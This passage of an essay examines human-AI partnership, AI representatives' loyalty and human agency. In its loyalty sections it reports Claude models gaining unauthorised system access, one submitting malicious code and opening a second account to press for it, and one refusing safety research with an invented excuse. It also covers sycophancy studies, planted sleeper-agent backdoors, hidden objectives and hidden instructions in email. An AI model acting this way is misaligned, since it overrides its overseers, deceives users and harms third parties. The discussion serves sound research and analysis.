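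A halt would also need a plan for ending it safely, which is Benson-Tilsen's best argument for starting now. If enhancement is the only safe way to end the halt, having it a year earlier is worth as much as extending the halt by a year. Some funders are interested, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund held a grant round on human self-enhancement in 2026, according to *SFF's HSEE grant round*.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI designed specifically for biotechnology could speed up the laboratory work. It wouldn't shorten the wait for enhanced children to grow up. Enhancing adults would avoid that wait, but Benson-Tilsen expects the research to take decades, because each experiment on an adult brain could last months or years and no method has strong evidence behind it. He says he would probably leave his own work to join a project for adults on the scale of the Manhattan Project if someone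 started one.

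## Does a person still add anything to a more capable machine?

Enhanced children won't be adults until the late 2040s at the earliest. Until then, the human in any human-AI pair will have an ordinary brain, while AI will keep improving. The main objection to pairing is that the person will eventually slow the machine down, and the machine will then do better alone.

The computer scientist Hugo de Garis made an extreme version of this argument in *The Artilect War*, a paper from about 2008. He estimated that the brain processes 10¹⁶ bits per second, based on 10¹¹ neurons with 10⁴ connections each and about 10 bits per second per connection. A hand-held machine that stored one bit on each atom and switched it in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) would process about 10⁴⁰ bits per second. If someone added such a machine to their brain, the brain would do about one part in 10²⁴ of the processing.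 De Garis expected opponents of these machines to see little difference between a person with such a machine in their head and a machine with no person in it. 33rd Square's *Hugo De Garis Falls Out With The Transhumanists* (2012) quotes his later complaint that people who hope to "augment humanity" don't see that technology will "drown humanity".

Some supporters of merging partly agree. Kurzweil expected brain links to keep people level with AI for only a couple of extra decades, according to a 2015 survey by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy quoted in a comment on niplav's post. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" raised the objection again in June 2026.

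De Garis expected machines to store one bit per atom by about 2020, and they are still far from that. Counting bits is also a poor way to measure what a person contributes. On Loom, janus supplied perhaps 1 per cent of the information in a text and still decided its direction. The objection is much stronger when it concerns time rather than information.

### The speed limit

Amdahl's law limits what a human-AI pair can gain from a faster AI, just as it limits what a person can gain from a faster brain link. If a fraction *h* of a job has to stay with a person who can't work any faster, the pair can never be more than 1/*h* times as fast as the person alone. If 5 per cent of the work must stay human, the pair can be at most 20 times as fast. A fully automated rival has no such limit.

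| AI's speed on its share (human = 1) | Speed of the pair | Speed of the automated rival | Share of the pair's time that goes on the human part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 10 | 34% |
| 100 | 16.8 | 100 | 84% |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 1,000 | 98% |

At the highest speed in the table, the AI does 95 per cent of the work in 2 per cent of the time and waits for the rest. Giving the person more projects doesn't help, because someone who has to spend 5 per cent of their week on each project can handle only 20.

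The human share of the work could also grow. niplav points out that a very capable AI may use concepts that somebody has to translate before a person can follow them, which adds work for people. In research described by MIT Sloan (2026), Christian Catalini argues that AI can now produce complex work at almost no cost, while biology fixes the time a person needs to check it. He sees a real risk that companies will be flooded with unchecked output unless they invest in checking.

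People who do work that AI can't do can be paid well for a while. Coey (2026) models a firm whose output is the smaller of *A* and *B*, where AI can do the *A* tasks and only people can do the *B* tasks, such as working out what customers want. Once *A* is cheap, output depends entirely on *B*, so people who are good at *B* prosper. But the firm then has a strong reason to automate *B* as well. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by September 2026, OpenAI's agents were producing more than three days of research output per human day. If every project needed human and machine work in that ratio, faster agents wouldn't raise total output. To increase it, OpenAI would have to hire more people or give more of their work to the agents.

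The automated rival has limits too. Suppose nobody can speed up a further fraction *b* of the job, such as waiting for cells to grow. The pair's maximum speedup is then 1/(*h* + *b*) and the rival's is 1/*b*, so the rival can be faster by a factor of at most 1 + *h*/*b*. If *h* and *b* are both 5 per cent, the rival is at most twice as fast. In drug development, where trials take years, a few days of human judgement add very little to the total time. Software and financial trading involve much less waiting, so the human share matters far more there.

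### Overruling a machine that is usually right

A slow partner might still be worth having if they correct more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, and its user corrects 4 of the 5 errors but also replaces 8 of the right answers with wrong ones. The pair gets 95 + 4 − 8 = 91 cases right, 4 fewer than the AI would alone.

More generally, let *a* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the share of its errors that the user corrects, and *r* the share of its right answers that the user replaces with wrong ones. The pair's accuracy is *a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*c*, which is higher than *a* only if

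*c / r > a / (1 − a)*

The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right, here 19 to 1. The user corrects 80 per cent of the errors and spoils 8.4 per cent of the right answers, a ratio of 9.5. To improve on the AI, they would have to spoil fewer than 4 of the 95 right answers. If the AI's accuracy rises to 99 per cent, the ratio has to exceed 99, so a user who still corrects 80 per cent of the errors must spoil fewer than about 0.8 per cent of the right answers. A user who improves the accuracy of a weaker AI can therefore reduce the accuracy of a better one without changing their habits.

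Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. It is often easy for the pair to beat the person. A user who would score 80 alone scores 91 with this AI, although the AI would score 95 without them. Someone who compares their results only with their own past performance will conclude that the partnership works.

The user can improve the results without being better than the AI overall, as long as they are right more often than it is in the cases where they overrule it. Limiting which cases they see can therefore help. Suppose the AI flags 10 doubtful cases, which include 4 of its 5 errors, and the user reviews only those, correcting errors and spoiling right answers at the same rates as before. On average they correct 3.2 errors and spoil 0.5 right answers, and the pair scores 97.7. This works only if the AI's errors are concentrated in the cases it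 flags.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. If each of the four errors would have killed a patient, and each of the eight rejected answers led only to an unnecessary second test, the user did far more good than harm.

### What human-AI teams have achieved

Chess has the longest record of people playing in partnership with machines. Garry Kasparov lost to IBM's Deep Blue in 1997 and the next year played a match in which both players could consult a computer. In 2005 an online tournament admitted any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, beating grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov attributed their win to their method of working with the programs.

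According to Coey, the best human-computer chess teams beat both the best people and the best programs from 2005 to around 2014. People could help because the programs still misjudged some kinds of position that a person could recognise. As those errors became rarer, players had to be more selective about overruling the program, and one bad decision can lose a 40-move game. Still, people remained useful for up to 17 years after a machine beat the world champion. That is encouraging for pairing, although AI is now improving much faster than chess programs did.

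*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the combination 69. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 and the combination 90.

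Those two experiments fit the general pattern. Combining people with AI produced a gain where the people were better than the AI and a loss where the AI was better. Combinations also did better at creating things than at making decisions, though few of the experiments involved creation. The AI in these studies is now very old, and much of it did only narrow classification. But if the pattern still holds, pairing would now produce a loss on many more tasks, because AI has become better than people at them.

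Newer trials in medicine have mostly had similar results. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Selin Everett and colleagues gave 70 clinicians written cases to diagnose. Those using conventional resources averaged 75 per cent. The others worked with an AI that gave an opinion and then listed where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed. They averaged 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 per cent when the clinician did. The AI alone scored 90 per cent. Its lead over the pairs wasn't statistically significant, so the trial doesn't prove that adding a clinician lowered the score, but there is no sign that it helped.

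In a trial that Andrew Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, language models given the full description of a patient identified a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People without medical training who consulted the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than a control group. Many left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from the model's answer. Overruling the model was only part of the problem here, because much of the information got lost between the person and the model.

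Breast screening is the best large success for human-AI pairing. Sweden's MASAI trial, with about 106,000 women, used AI to sort mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that this method found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual two readers, and cut readings by 44 per cent. The method resembles the flagging example above, in which human attention goes mainly to the cases that need it. But no group in the trial relied on AI alone, so the trial did not measure how much the radiologists added.

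Trials in programming have the same gap, because they test whether AI helps developers but not whether developers improve on what the AI can do alone. In 2025 METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks on software they knew well. They took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, although they believed it had sped them up. By early 2026, METR's newer data showed returning developers taking about 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR considered the new data unreliable, partly because many developers no longer wanted to do tasks without AI. Now that agents can do a day's work alone, it is at least as important to find out whether adding a developer improves the result.

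### Two cases in mathematics

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI, Claude. According to his account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a realistic setting that resembled it. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

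A trick that works in an easier version of the problem has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The substitute was a chain of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetrical function into another. One of Claude's contributions was to suggest how long the chain should be (√*X* steps for a sum of length *X*), which Alpöge expected to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". So the AI contributed at least one of the ideas, as well as helping with details.

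Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have solved the problem alone. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says more cautiously that the proof, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the AI.

By comparison, in an August attempt at the same problem, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed and had 60 other copies of itself check its approaches. Scientific American's *No, AI didn’t just solve the thorniest problem in math* reports that the people in charge did little more than tell it to "keep going". Claude produced only a partial result, about the percentage of the points in question that lie where the hypothesis predicts, and the mathematician Maynard saw no way to get from there to a full proof. Anthropic adds that Alpöge and a colleague examined the work to understand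 how it related to earlier results.

Three months later, with Alpöge guiding it, Claude helped solve the whole problem. This is decent evidence that his guidance mattered, but it is far from a controlled experiment. Claude may have improved in between, and Alpöge's timeline starts with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October, which nobody had in August. Marcus may be right, but to show it, someone would have to repeat the later attempt without an expert.

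OpenAI took a very different approach. Also on 6 October, it released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, most of them from a single prompt. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro, that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, and that the papers form 372 families of related results. That is a success rate of around 9 per cent. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising the company called the release "the beginning, not the completion".

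People still supplied the problems, but nobody had to steer the model through most of them. Alpöge's timeline covers about six weeks, and one expert who spent that long on each of the 372 families would need 43 years. Expert guidance can be worth that time on the most famous problem in mathematics, but for hundreds of less famous ones it makes more sense to run the model without a guide and accept that it fails 91 per cent of the time.

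Human checking would also have been slow. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Someone reading one line per second for eight hours a day would need 590 days to read it. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day by running several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). People still have to confirm that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less reading. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's informal outline "reads like it was written by an insane person", and took the proof seriously only because of the Lean code.

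Catalini's limit on checking doesn't apply to every field. As Marcus points out, formal verification is straightforward in mathematics and difficult almost everywhere else. No program can certify a business plan or a treaty, so people who are good at checking those will probably remain useful for longer.

### People as the source of aims

People who no longer improve an AI's answers might still decide what the AI is for. A patient adds no skill to an operation, but even the most skilful surgeon needs the patient's consent. Greenblatt's AI representative could likewise serve a person because the aims it pursues are that person's.

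The overruling calculation supports this reply up to a point. If the question is what a person wants, their own answer is usually right by definition, so *r* is close to zero and even an occasional correction helps. But *r* isn't exactly zero, because people make choices they regret. niplav also doubts that the brain keeps a person's final aims separate from their habits and their ideas about how to get things. If niplav is right, an AI can't simply extract the aims, and the person may have to work them out as they go.

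Mathematicians are already arguing about how to separate responsibility from skill. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of them have signed since June, holds that credit and responsibility for results "continue to belong to humans". David Holmes, who helped write it, told Quanta Magazine that authorship used to combine having the idea, writing the text, answering questions and taking responsibility for mistakes, and that a language model can't do all of these. Hexagon, a new site for mathematics papers, requires a person to take responsibility for each paper and disclose how much of it they understand. Anthropic lists Claude as an author, while OpenAI signs papers as a company without naming anyone. Someone who takes responsibility for a proof they don't understand probably can't find its errors.

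Relying on aims and consent concedes a lot, because Licklider, and later Kees and janus, wanted people in the partnership for their usefulness. If people contribute only their consent, an employer has no reason to pay them, and others will ask for their consent only where the law or property rights require it. Surgeons, for example, ask for patients' consent partly because they can lose their licences if they don't. The reply therefore assumes that people still have the rights and property that gradual disempowerment threatens to take away.

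Human speed also limits a human-AI pair. An AI that works 1,000 times as fast as a person does about four working years of human labour while its owner sleeps for eight hours. An owner who insisted on approving every step would hold up nearly all of that work. To keep pace with rivals that don't wait for human approval, the owner would have to approve broad plans in advance and trust the AI to decide the rest.

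## Can the representative be trusted to serve its person?

Approving broad plans and letting an AI decide the rest makes sense only if the AI acts in its owner's interests. An obvious objection is that proposals for AI representatives assume this, which is most of what alignment researchers are trying to achieve.

### The circularity objection

Greenblatt's representatives have to keep up with everyone else's AI. If that AI is superintelligent, the representative has to be superintelligent too. Its person then can't check its advice by working through the problem, and has to trust that its builders gave it the right aims. Unless the builders have already solved alignment, they can't ensure this, and they would be giving everyone a copy of the kind of AI they feared.

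The plan is therefore close to circular as protection against AI that pursues its own aims. It works better against gradual disempowerment, which could happen even if every AI were loyal to its owner.

A weaker representative is one possible compromise. People could reasonably trust a model that can't plan and hide a long deception, and use it to check a stronger model's work. But it would miss whatever it couldn't understand, and it would probably negotiate badly against a stronger AI.

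### Is one person easier to serve than humanity?

Supporters can reply that aligning an AI to one person is easier than aligning it to humanity. People disagree about what is good for humanity, so somebody has to decide whose view counts. One person can answer questions about what they want and complain when the AI gets it wrong.

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Greenblatt made a related argument about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to help users but also to be good in a broader sense, and Greenblatt objected that people disagree deeply about what goodness is. He would prefer an AI that acts as a fiduciary, someone with a duty to put a client's interests first, but with limits on what it will help with.

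One advantage of an AI meant to serve its user is that failures would be easier to recognise. Greenblatt had heard of Claude refusing to help with safety research and inventing a poor excuse. That is plainly a fault in such an AI, but in one meant to do good it could pass for moral judgement. He also reported that some people, especially at Anthropic, think general virtue is an easier target than serving the user. He is sceptical, and doesn't think anyone has tested it.

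A simpler target solves only part of the problem, because developers still have to get a model to pursue it in acceptable ways. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems without permission, and another during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

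As Greenblatt understands the institute's incident, Claude submitted a change containing malicious code to a public software project. When the maintainer refused it, Claude opened a second account to argue that the change was harmless. Nobody had asked it to do this, but Claude had apparently come to believe it would help with the task the testers had set. A representative with the same habit might lie to a seller to get its person a better price. These were hacking tests, and the testers had deliberately left out some safeguards, so the incidents don't show how often a consumer product would behave this way.

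The best outside evidence on how far anyone can rely on alignment training comes from METR. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment because they probably can't do much in secret, tests make severe hidden misalignment unlikely, and safeguards would probably limit the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to the safeguards or alignment training. They also thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied on limited capabilities a year earlier, when the models were much weaker.

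This is bad news for representatives, because they have to be competitive and so can't stay safe by being weak. It is only indirect evidence against the reply, since Anthropic doesn't train Claude to serve one person above everyone else, and the review was fairly light and concerned catastrophes rather than bad advice. Still, a leading AI company couldn't convince outside experts that its alignment training was enough by itself. Supporters who think aligning an AI to one person is much easier would have to show it by experiment.

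### Agents that work for their supplier

An agent can be perfectly aligned with the company that supplies it and still not serve its user. Suppose 100 million people each spend $5,000 a year through their agents, and the supplier steers those users towards sellers that pay it a commission. If this raises prices by 2 per cent, each user loses $100 a year and hardly notices, and together they lose $10 billion a year.

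*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of agent. A platform agent is designed to act in the interests of the company that controls it, which is either a platform company or hopes to become one. An agent advocate is under its user's control and acts only in the user's interests.

The distinction comes from Kapoor and colleagues' analysis of middlemen. A lawyer represents one side, whereas a matchmaker mediates between two. Some middlemen also set the terms on which the two sides can deal with each other. Kapoor and colleagues argue that today's platforms do this while taking a cut, and that agents would give them more power to do it.

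Targeted advertising now relies on statistical averages and fails with most people. An agent with years of someone's messages would know them as well as a close friend does, so it could find the argument most likely to persuade them. Shoppers can compare prices on several sites, but they would do so less often if an agent shopped for them. Switching agents would also get harder, because a new one would have to learn everything about the person again.

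Meta's Muse fits at least half of the definition of a platform agent, because Meta controls it. Commissions and a preference for Meta's own services could bias the agent even if Meta keeps its promise about advertising.

Kapoor and colleagues propose three remedies. They want the public to have access to computing power and to capable models that platforms don't own. Independent firms could build agents on closed models from companies like OpenAI, but Kapoor and colleagues consider this "too fragile a foundation" because those companies could change their strategy. They prefer models with published weights and want democratic governments to fund public ones.

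They also want open technical standards. Agents would carry credentials that record which model they use, what they can do and who is accountable for them. Shared protocols would let agents from different suppliers communicate, and independent clearinghouses would handle their transactions and watch for fraud and collusion.

Finally, regulators would stop platforms from shutting out competitors. For example, they could ban shopping sites from blocking outside agents and require suppliers to let users take their data elsewhere.

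The proposal to publish model weights conflicts with Greenblatt's post, which preferred mandatory interoperability because published weights could help people make bioweapons. Published weights can't be taken back, so they protect users better than interoperability does against a supplier that changes its mind, but this also means nobody can add a filter later.

Kapoor and colleagues admit that platform agents will probably be more convenient, that a firm selling agent advocates would face the same temptations as a platform, and that earlier attempts to decentralise technology have often failed. They also call the problem of making an agent loyal "far from solved". Their remedies would remove a reason for suppliers to build disloyal agents, but an independent firm could still build one by accident.

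### What a duty of loyalty would require

*Rise of the Knowmebots* (Whitt, 2025) separates an agent's ability to act ("agenticity") from its authority to represent someone ("agentiality"). An agent with access to a bank account can empty it even if its user hasn't authorised it to. Whitt thinks authority should grow with ability, so an agent that signs leases would need much clearer consent than one that looks up opening hours. Signs of real authority include informed consent, clear instructions and independence from the platform.

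Whitt warns that without enforceable duties, personal agents could become "double agents" that seem to work for their users while secretly working for someone else. He borrows the term from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who asked how anyone would know whether a chatbot had picked a hotel because of a kickback.

Fiduciary law deals with a similar problem in human professions. People give doctors and lawyers private information and power over their affairs because these professionals have expertise that their patients and clients lack. The law therefore requires the professionals to use that power for the people they serve. Whitt proposes three levels of duty for companies that supply agents.

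| Duty | What the company must do | Example: an agent that finds its user a flat |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Take reasonable steps to avoid harming the user | It protects the user's bank details |
| Thin loyalty | Avoid conflicts of interest | Its supplier takes no money from landlords |
| Thick loyalty | Actively promote the user's best interests | It points out a bad clause and argues for a lower rent |

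Only thick loyalty comes close to what Greenblatt wants from a representative. Whitt would have companies accept these duties voluntarily, which could help honest firms prove their intentions but wouldn't bind anyone else. Few firms have accepted them so far. Loyalty may also be hard to pay for. Whitt discusses a Google DeepMind researchers' example in which users want privacy protections so strong that the developer loses the data it needs to make money.

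A legal duty binds the company, not the model, so a company could accept the duty sincerely and still sell an agent it had failed to make loyal. A court could then order compensation, but only if somebody discovered and proved the failure.

Full loyalty to a user can also harm other people. Patel wants AI to work like a lawyer, who defends even clients who seem guilty, because the system works best when everyone has someone on their side. He complained that, under its constitution, Claude should trust Anthropic more than its users. The constitution also compares Claude to a contractor who builds what the client wants but follows the safety codes. Greenblatt agreed that putting Anthropic above users was bad for users, but he also gave the best argument for limiting Claude's loyalty to them. A government that wants to do something villainous needs thousands of employees to cooperate, and some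 of them will refuse or tell the press. Perfectly loyal AI would remove that check. He doubted that the constitution would solve the problem, because the most powerful actors would override it and its limits would apply only to ordinary users.

Human fiduciaries already have such limits. For example, a lawyer may defend a criminal but may not help with the crime. An AI representative could have similar limits and still be loyal, as long as its user knew what they were.

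### Sycophancy

An agent can fail its user through sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. Training on human ratings is partly responsible, because people often give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of releasing it because it flattered users too much. The company said that an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

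Myra Cheng and colleagues tested 11 language models in a study that *Science* published in 2026. The models endorsed what users had done about 50 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had judged the posters to be at fault, the models still sided with them in 51 per cent of cases. A friend who took someone's side that often when nearly everyone else thought they were wrong would be a poor adviser. Reddit users aren't an infallible standard, though, and newer models may do better.

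In the same study, people who discussed a conflict with a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also trusted that model more and were more likely to want to use it again. These findings are a serious problem for Greenblatt's hope that firms will compete to sell the most faithful representative. If customers mistake flattery for loyalty, competition will produce flattering agents even when no supplier has a hidden motive.

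The study shows how much a person's wishes and interests can differ. Suppose someone wants to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. A sycophantic agent praises the idea and transfers the money. A paternalistic one decides the investment is a mistake and finds reasons to delay. A loyal agent explains how often new restaurants fail and what losing the money would mean, then makes the transfer if its person still wants to go ahead.

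Researchers at Google DeepMind define an aligned assistant as one that benefits users when they ask it to and in the ways they expect. This rules out a paternalistic agent but doesn't clearly rule out a sycophantic one, because people who want praise may expect to get it. A better test is whether the person would still approve of the advice if they knew everything the agent knew when it gave it. The investor might well approve of an honest warning they had ignored, but would be unlikely to approve of an agent that knew the failure rate and kept quiet.

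### Loyalties the user can't see

Someone with access to a model's training, such as a company's leadership, a rogue employee, a government or an intruder, could make the model serve them in certain situations and behave normally the rest of the time. Corrupting a million human lawyers would mean bribing each one, and some would report it, but a hidden loyalty in one widely used model would reach every representative built on it. Further training on one person's data wouldn't necessarily remove that loyalty.

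Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2024 that this kind of behaviour can be hard to remove. They trained models to misbehave only when a particular cue appeared, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Because they planted it themselves, the experiment doesn't show that anyone has done this to a product. In its risk report, Anthropic treats deliberately engineered misalignment as a separate danger and rates the risk as low.

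Outsiders can also manipulate an agent after its release, using hidden instructions like the ones Gwern hopes to guard against. The agent may then act against its user even if its builder and supplier are honest. An agent that can read someone's email and spend their money is a much better target than one that only answers questions. Clearinghouses could block some attacks between agents, but they wouldn't detect an instruction hidden in an ordinary email.

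### What evidence could a user have?

Users' experience is weaker evidence that an agent serves them than it seems. They can judge whether an agent is pleasant and gets things done, but a sycophantic agent would also do well on both. Even large failures are easy to miss if they are rare. An agent that fails its user in 1 per cent of decisions has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 checks, and checks might never reveal a hidden loyalty that depends on a rare cue.

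Small biases are even harder to find. Suppose an agent steers its user into paying 2 per cent too much on each purchase, and the prices of similar goods vary with a standard deviation of 15 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the bias at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the user would need about (2.8 × 15 / 2)², or 441, purchases whose fair price they knew. Hardly anyone could do this alone, but a consumer group could do it easily with purchase records from a few thousand users.

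Sycophancy is easier for one person to test. They can describe a quarrel from their own side, then start a new conversation and describe it as if they were the other person. An honest adviser should reach about the same verdict both times. In 2025, Cheng and colleagues found that models sided with whoever was asking in 48 per cent of moral conflicts.

A published constitution lets users see what the company is aiming for, and Claude's constitution states that Claude is not purely its user's advocate. But Greenblatt and Patel both pointed out that the constitution's effect on Claude depends on training that Anthropic keeps private. Attestation, the cryptographic proof in Gwern's plan, can confirm that a server is running a particular model, but not that the model is loyal. The credentials that Kapoor and colleagues propose could certify that an agent has a fiduciary duty, but they would be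 only about as reliable as the tests behind them.

Inspectors can do much better if they can look inside the model. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to it failed. An ordinary user, like the team that failed, can only talk to the model. Outside inspectors would benefit from published weights but would usually still lack the training data.

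Users will therefore depend on professional auditors, who currently work on terms the companies set. Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redacted any part of it, though it made no redactions. When Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from a later assessment of its research, METR at least had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on that evidence. An auditor of personal agents would need the same right, since users can't allow for missing evidence they don't know about.

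A supplier's account of its own failure deserves less weight. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints a critic's complaint that Anthropic wrote to Congress blaming a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude hacked other people's systems. Anthropic later retreated from that position, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

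Who pays for the agent may be the easiest thing for a user to find out. A company that earns its money from subscriptions and is liable for breaches of loyalty has less reason to cheat its users than one that earns commissions. Users can also ask another company's agent to check an important decision. Two agents built on the same model could share its faults, so a second opinion is most useful if it comes from a different model and a supplier with a different source of income.

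## What it takes for a person to remain the one who decides

An honest, loyal AI agent could still leave its user with little to decide. Someone who approves everything their agent suggests may be safe and well off without running their own life. They risk losing agency, the capacity to form aims, choose for reasons they understand, and have their choices take effect.

A possible reply is that the AI could become part of the person, so that its decisions would be theirs.

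### The extended mind

This reply draws on *The extended mind*, in which the philosophers Clark and Chalmers (1998) argued that thinking doesn't always happen entirely inside the head. Players of the computer game Tetris can turn a falling shape by pressing a button, which takes about 300 milliseconds, or in their heads, which takes about 1,000. They often press the button just to find out whether the shape fits. Most people would call turning the shape thinking if an implant did it, so Clark and Chalmers count the button as part of the thinking too.

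"The Extended Mind" uses as its main example Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. He wants to see an exhibition, looks up the museum's address in his notebook and walks to 53rd Street. Inga does the same from memory. The paper argues that information counts as a belief because of how it guides what someone does, and that the notebook guides Otto in the same way that memory guides Inga. The address is therefore one of Otto's beliefs even while the notebook is closed.

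Four features of Otto's case support this conclusion. When the notebook is relevant, he rarely acts without consulting it. He can get at the information easily, he automatically accepts what he finds, and he consciously accepted the information at some point in the past. Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether the last condition is necessary.

On this account, a personal agent that runs all day could meet two conditions for being part of its user's mind, constant use and easy access. But an AI with its own reasoning reaches conclusions its user has never considered, so it can't meet the condition that the user accepted them earlier. Even without that condition, the user must still automatically accept what the AI tells them, which is dangerous because it means they no longer check it.

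An AI that does its own reasoning could still be part of a person's mind. Clark and Chalmers think that a spouse, a secretary or an accountant could hold some of a person's beliefs, given enough trust, reliance and access. The most doubtful premise is that the AI plays the same role as memory. In their example, Otto looks up the museum's address in his notebook after he has decided to see an exhibition, whereas an AI agent may choose the exhibition for him.

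Even an AI that met every condition for being part of its user's mind might not leave the user in control, because people can struggle against parts of their own minds, such as phobias. The extended mind thesis still gives users a good argument for legal protection. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If so, a company that changes a user's agent overnight may be doing something closer to altering the user than to updating a product.

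Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, apply the idea to current AI under the name "AI as part of self". They argue that AI already influences what people notice and which options they consider before they deliberate, and that controlling the AI from outside can't address this influence. They conclude that designers must make the person and the AI safe as a single system. People would still set goals and make value judgements, as in Licklider's plan.

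For a person to remain the one who decides, the AI should justify its answers, show where its information comes from, admit uncertainty, help the user compare sources, and prompt them to check when the stakes are high. The user should also be able to see what the AI is paying attention to.

The weakest premise is that outsiders can't control the influence. A regulator can use test accounts to learn which options a system hides, without treating the system as part of anyone's mind. The requirements are sensible, but they would be just as useful in an AI that was clearly a separate adviser. They also conflict with the 1998 conditions, because a user who keeps comparing sources isn't accepting answers automatically. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework.

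### Would anyone be left after a merge?

Otto's notebook doesn't alter his brain, but the philosopher Susan Schneider thinks a merge could end the person it was supposed to strengthen. In her interview with Horgan, *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she imagines a shop that sells a package called Merge, which moves all of a customer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

One of Schneider's arguments in *Mind design*, an extract from her book *Artificial You*, is about consciousness. If microchips can't support conscious experience and the package replaces the parts of the brain that do, the customer's experience would end, even if what remained talked and worked as before. She calls the result a "zombie", the philosophers' term for something that behaves like a person but feels nothing.

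Her other argument is about identity. If being a particular person depends on having a well-functioning brain of one's own, that person would no longer exist once the package replaced too much of that brain, even if the successor was conscious and remembered their life.

Both conclusions follow, but Schneider offers the key premises as suppositions. The premise about microchips is the most open to doubt. In 1995 Chalmers imagined replacing neurons one at a time with chips that did exactly the same job. The person would go on behaving normally, so if their experience were fading, they would sincerely insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers found this hard to believe and concluded that the experience would probably remain. This is a good reply for exact replacements but a weaker one for enhancements, which are meant to do a different job from the tissue they replace.

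The identity argument has no clear threshold. The Next Web (2019) reports Schneider's view that a few chips "wouldn't have a dire impact", and that any cut-off, such as 15 or 75 per cent, seems arbitrary. She sounds more cautious in the interview with Horgan, where she says she would be very careful about adding even one chip and prefers slow, biological enhancement. The lack of a threshold doesn't refute her, since a man can be bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs he must lose. But it would leave customers unable to tell which upgrade to refuse.

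Current implants add electrodes without replacing working parts of the brain, so these arguments mostly apply to uploading and the more extreme merges. The arguments are also compatible with the extended mind thesis, since Clark and Chalmers held that some beliefs are outside the head but allowed that experiences might depend only on what is inside it.

### How following someone's intent could narrow their choices

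An AI doesn't have to touch the brain to change what someone wants. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that even an AI that perfectly understands and follows its user's intent could do this. Their argument has three premises:

1. People's intentions come partly from their surroundings, including any AI they use.
2. An AI that tries to satisfy people's intentions will find this easier if the intentions are simple and predictable.
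3. People can feel in control when they aren't, so they may not notice their intentions changing.

They conclude that such an AI will tend to narrow what people want unless its objective separately penalises the loss of agency.

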